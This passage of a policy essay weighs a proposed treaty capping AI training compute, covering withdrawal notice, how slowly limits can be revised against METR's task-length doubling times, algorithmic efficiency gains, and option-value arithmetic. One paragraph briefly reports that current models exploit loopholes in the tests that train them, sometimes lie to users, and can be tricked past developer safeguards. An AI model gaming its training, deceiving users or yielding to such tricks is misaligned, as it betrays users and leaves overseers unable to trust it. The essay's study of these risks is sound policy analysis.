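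His withdrawal clause would shorten the commitment further by letting a state leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a large data centre so far took about that long, so a signatory could respond if a country outside the agreement began building one. Nearly three-quarters of the 86 agreements in a study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau require longer notice. The state that wants to leave usually decides for itself what counts as extraordinary. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave its missile defence treaty with Russia, citing threats from terrorists and hostile states.

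Finke would drop the clause if no outside country could build advanced AI, partly because he considers the Washington Naval Treaty relatively successful. That treaty's record is more discouraging than he suggests. Any party could end it as early as the end of 1936 by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

Neither draft includes a fallback between keeping the whole limit and losing all of it, such as the cautious catch limits the whaling commission's chair proposed in 2004. Finke expects the parties to raise a compute limit in steps, so they could decide at the start that if they fail to agree after five years, the limit rises by one step, such as a doubling, and stays there until the next vote. Governments that wanted the limit gone would then gain little by rejecting every proposal, and those that wanted to keep it would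 have a reason to negotiate better conditions.

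## Whether revision can keep pace with AI and learn while a limit holds

Finke's proposal gives governments five years to work out when to raise a compute limit, and changing a limit under the ozone treaty takes about a year once someone has proposed a new one. AI developers improve their models far faster than CFC makers expanded production, so a procedure that suited ozone may be too slow for AI. The parties would also need to learn while a limit holds, because otherwise they would have no grounds for changing it.

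### How much changes during one revision

An adjustment under Article 2(9) takes at least twelve months, a delay that mattered little for ozone. Newman's simulation of a world without the treaty assumed that emissions of ozone-depleting gases would grow by 3% a year, so a one-year wait meant yearly emissions about 3% higher.

A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months. If it doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/4) = 8 during the fastest possible ozone adjustment, which takes 12 months. The table compares several procedures using three reported AI doubling times.

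| Procedure | Time | Growth, doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency AI threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft, until governments must confirm it | 30 days | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| EU compute threshold, if neither the Parliament nor the Council extends its review | 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Average gap between NIH's revisions, 1978–1982 | 3.5 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
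| Ozone adjustment | 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 10 |
| Adding Novichoks to the chemical weapons list, from the first proposal | 19 months | 6.6 | 27 | 39 |

Some procedures are quick because few people take part in the decision. The ozone treaty requires six months' notice of a proposal, which gives its 198 parties time to consult their ministries and industries. An AI treaty with many voting members would probably need something similar, which would put it among the slower procedures in the table.

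### What the AI doubling times measure

The doubling times come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and describe the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR pays skilled programmers and engineers to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which it should succeed half the time, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the model can do, though the model may finish it in a few minutes.

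METR (2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's chart later showed a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the update of 20 November 2026 gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and that recent models can finish tasks that take a person roughly a working week.

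The trend in time horizons is more robust than any single measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the human testers needed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. If the 3.6-month doubling time is equally robust, horizons would grow about 8- to 13-fold during an ozone adjustment.

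METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most have answers that a computer can check. The November update added more open-ended work, where models did much worse. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

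In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam thinks the benchmark trend is a poor guide to real work. He uses data OpenAI and Google published about tasks their researchers give to AI agents. On his reading, agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after he adjusts for badly specified tasks, and agents at Google only on tasks of about nine minutes. Extrapolating METR's chart gives a figure 33 times higher than his OpenAI figure, and he finds the gap has been widening.

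The same data look less reassuring at a lower standard of reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in its November edition, reports that between March and October 2026 agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to the midpoints of those two bands gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves barely moves, from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve rests on only two points, and the 80% figures are extrapolated well beyond them. Still, Naam and METR could both be right if agents are quickly getting better at sometimes finishing long tasks but remain unreliable on short ones. Reliability matters most to someone using AI to write payroll software, but a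 treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe has to account for what a model can sometimes do, particularly if a criminal can simply try again.

The doubling time shows how quickly the evidence behind a limit goes out of date, but none of these numbers measures danger. A model that can do tasks eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous, and the risk may jump when a model first becomes able to carry out a particular attack from start to finish.

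Progress may also be speeding up. METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the gain. If a four-month doubling time fell to two months, growth during an ozone adjustment would be 64-fold instead of 8-fold. But METR measured Anthropic's internal capability index, not time horizons, and Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the acceleration to higher spending.

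### How a fixed compute threshold loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer arithmetic operations. If the efficiency of training improves by a factor of g each year, a run of C operations in year t does the work of

C × gᵗ

operations today. The usual estimate, by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that g is about 3. After three years, a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft would then do the work of 3³ = 27 times as much computation now. To keep the limit's original meaning, the parties would have to lower it to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP.

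Newer estimates vary widely:

- *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year.
- *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the total gain at about 3,360 times over a period for which Ho and colleagues found 22,000. Spread over ten years, these are 2.3 and 2.7 times a year, so the dispute is smaller than it looks.
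- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for pairs of models with equal ability and compares the computation behind each. The yearly savings run from 2 times to 400 times, with a median of about 10. The paper calls this method quite unreliable because there are so few pairs.

The choice of g decides how long the draft treaty's limits would mean anything.

| Yearly gain (g) | Work done by a 10²⁴ run after one year | After three years | Years until a 10²² run matches a 10²⁴ run today |
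|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 5.5 |
| 3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 |
| 6 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 |
| 10 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 2 |

The last column matters most for enforcement because the draft leaves runs below 10²² FLOP unmonitored. At a threefold yearly gain, an unmonitored run could do in about four years what the treaty would forbid today. Small hidden clusters would become useful even sooner, since after three years the two-year run on 16 H100 chips would take only about 27 days. Chips also get about 1.3 times cheaper each year for the same performance, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors must either watch a large share of the world's chips from the start or keep widening what they watch.

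The treaty could lower the threshold by a factor of three each year by default, much as the 1987 CFC schedule tightened unless a large majority voted to stop it. If algorithms actually became 2.3 times more efficient each year, the threshold would be about 2.2 times too strict after three years. If they became 10 times more efficient each year, it would be 37 times too loose. A panel would have to correct the rate, and it could not rely on a smooth trend. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gains it measures, on a logarithmic scale, to a single design change, the switch to the transformer. Today's language models run on this type of network. Another change of that size could make a threshold obsolete between two meetings.

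The parties can also cope with slow revision by leaving a margin of safety. If changing the limit takes a year and g is 3, they can set it at a third of the level that worries them. If g is 10, they need to set it at a tenth. With a thirty-day procedure and g = 3, a margin of about 10% is enough. For a compute threshold, a slow procedure is a smaller problem than uncertainty about the dangerous level, which nobody can state to within a factor of ten, or probably a hundred. However, a sudden jump in efficiency would defeat any margin based on the average rate.

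### Gains that no training threshold counts

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers, giving it tools such as a web browser, or letting it use more computation on each question (inference-time scaling). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that these methods add a further threefold gain in efficiency each year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from better training methods, that would make models 9 times more efficient each year and 729 times more efficient after three years. The estimate is rough and comes from a company describing its own work, but if it is roughly right, a threshold on training operations would miss about half of the improvement.

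Finke accepts that AI would keep advancing under a compute limit, even one lower than developers already use. The limit would slow the advance, however, giving the parties more time to revise. The computation behind the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Better training methods and later improvements each multiply this by three, for a total of 45 times a year. Holding computation constant would reduce the total to 9. If task length keeps its present relation to that total, its doubling time would lengthen from four months to about seven, or to about ten if later improvements are left out of both totals. During a twelve-month adjustment, task length would then grow two or three times instead of eight. This calculation assumes that research continues as before, but the actual slowdown could be larger or smaller. Developers with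 fewer chips would run fewer experiments, but AI systems might do more of the research themselves.

Scher and colleagues would close the remaining gap by restricting the research itself. This brings back the discovery claim in its strongest form, because the parties would be forbidding some of the work that produces knowledge about AI.

### Learning from what the limit permits

Chemists could study chlorine's reactions with ozone in the laboratory without anyone making more CFCs, and biologists could do the suspect experiments behind barriers, as the polyoma team did. In both cases researchers could study the hazard on a scale too small to cause harm, and the discovery claim largely failed. People disagree about whether AI's hazards can be studied this way.

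Much of the evidence that worries safety researchers came from models that people already use. Scher and colleagues note that users can trick the best models into giving answers that developers try to block, and that models exploit loopholes in the tests that train them and sometimes lie to their users. Researchers could keep studying these problems under a cap, and they could also look inside existing models for the concepts that drive their answers. Finke expects that companies would still be allowed to run systems at least as powerful as today's, and he adds that a period under the limit would show how it affects safety research.

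It also helps here that a fixed threshold becomes less strict over time. A model trained just under the cap would be more capable each year, so researchers would meet stronger systems gradually and have time to test each generation. The parties could even choose that pace by lowering the cap to offset only part of the gains in efficiency. If they lowered it enough to cancel every gain, AI would stay at one level of ability and they would learn much less about the next.

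The opposing view is that the worst failures won't appear first on a small scale. Scher and colleagues expect far harder problems in aligning AI with human intentions to appear only at advanced levels of capability, when humanity could not recover from a mistake. A weak model may behave well because it can't do otherwise, so its good behavior is little evidence of how a strong one would behave. Depp thinks people discover AI's dangers only by using it. Scher's group agrees with much of this but draws the opposite conclusion because, unlike Depp, it doesn't expect society to survive the failures and correct them.

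There is some technical evidence that small experiments can mislead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that the value of a new training method depends on the scale of the run. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the methods developed over a decade may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in chips over the same period. Someone who tested those methods only at that scale would have badly underestimated their effect in a large model. But the researchers found this by studying how the gain changes with scale, and an inspectorate could do the same across the range a cap permits and extrapolate beyond it. The extrapolation would be weakest for an ability that appears suddenly.

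How much can be learned while a limit holds therefore depends on the question. Tests on existing models can show whether a safeguard against misuse works, since attackers can try to break it now. Estimating how fast training is getting more efficient requires a series of monitored runs. Smaller systems can provide evidence about whether a method for aligning today's models would still work on one that outthinks its overseers, but they probably can't settle it. A condition for relaxing the limit would depend most on that last question.

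### Evidence that exists but that parties cannot see

A more ordinary obstacle is that AI companies may withhold evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the assessors found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could publish its broad conclusions and say where they rested on redacted material, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Mother Jones notes that METR has access only because company policy allows it. Western governments kept what they knew about Novichoks secret for a similar reason, and a treaty's panel that depended on voluntary disclosure would face the same problem with AI companies.

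Much of the recent writing on AI policy also argues for rules that produce evidence. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose useless measures and those that wait may be too late. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to those who want strong proof before any regulation. They pointed out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used the same demand to delay action, and argued that regulation should first aim to find and study the risks. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, writing in *Science* the same year, were more cautious about restrictions but also wanted policy to generate evidence, for instance by protecting outside researchers who test models. OpenAI itself, in its November report, called for laws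 requiring developers to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up AI research.

The parties can require reports without a cap, so a critic can fairly ask why they should add one before the reports come in. The answer depends partly on whether the reports would arrive in time. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* says that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, reacted to METR's findings by calling for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place. Mother Jones describes warnings of disaster within months as outliers even among people who fear such disasters. METR could measure the acceleration only because Anthropic's work was already under way, so the unrestricted development that worries Christiano also produced the evidence for his call for a pause.

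### The value of keeping a choice open

Two 1974 papers separately worked out how to compare acting now with waiting to learn. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considered whether to develop a piece of wild land, and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* reached a similar result for irreversible investments in general. Development cannot be undone, but someone who waits can still develop the land later. If waiting will bring information, the reversible choice has extra worth, called option value, that an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out.

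Suppose a new technology brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods but has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, any use causes a single, irreversible loss of 1,000. A government can allow it, ban it permanently, or ban it for one period, learn during that time whether it is dangerous, and lift the ban if it is safe.

| Choice | Calculation | Value if the loss is 1,000 | Value if the loss is 100 |
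|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2 × 10 − 0.05 × loss | −30 | 15 |
| Permanent limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit for one period, lifted if safe | 0.95 × 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

If the loss is 1,000, the temporary limit is the best choice. It gives up the first period's benefit but allows the second period's in the 95% of cases where the technology proves safe. A government that could not learn would do best to forbid the technology and get 0, so the chance to learn and revise is worth 9.5. If the loss is 100, leaving the technology unrestricted is worth 15, and any limit is worth less.

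If b is the benefit per period and p is the chance of danger, the temporary limit is better than no limit when the loss is more than b × (1 + p)/p. At p = 5%, that is 21 periods' worth of benefit, or 210 in this example. If the limit lasted five years, as Finke proposes, the loss would have to exceed 105 years of the benefits that the limit holds back. A catastrophe that killed much of humanity would exceed that threshold, but a costly wave of cyberattacks probably would not. A government doesn't need to know p or the loss exactly, only whether the loss exceeds the threshold, though people who argue about AI treaties often disagree about that.

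The value of 9.5 also depends on the government always learning the truth and always being able to act on it. If the government learns the truth with probability q, the parties can then agree to lift the limit with probability r, and the limit otherwise stays, the value is 9.5 × q × r. If q and r are both 0.5, the value falls to about 2.4. Where a minority can block revision, as in the whaling commission, r may be close to zero, and a temporary limit is then worth little more than a permanent one.

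An expiry date removes the risk of a blocked revision, but the limit may lapse before anyone has learned whether the technology is dangerous. The technology then goes ahead with its 5% chance of disaster, and the second period is worth 10 − 50 = −40. Even if the parties always act correctly on what they learn, an expiring limit is worth more than a permanent one only if their chance of learning in time is above 81%.

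Strict believers in the discovery claim would set q at zero, because they think waiting by itself teaches nothing. A small contained trial may then be the best choice. Suppose it brings a benefit of 1 in the first period, reveals the truth, and causes a loss of only 50 if the technology is dangerous, because the barriers hold. Its value is 1 − 0.05 × 50 + 9.5 = 8, which is better than waiting unless q is at least 84%. The DNA guidelines roughly fit this case. If the barriers cannot hold, as Scher and colleagues believe of superintelligence, the trial risks the full loss of 1,000 and is worth 1 − 50 + 9.5 = −39.5, which is worse than having no limit.
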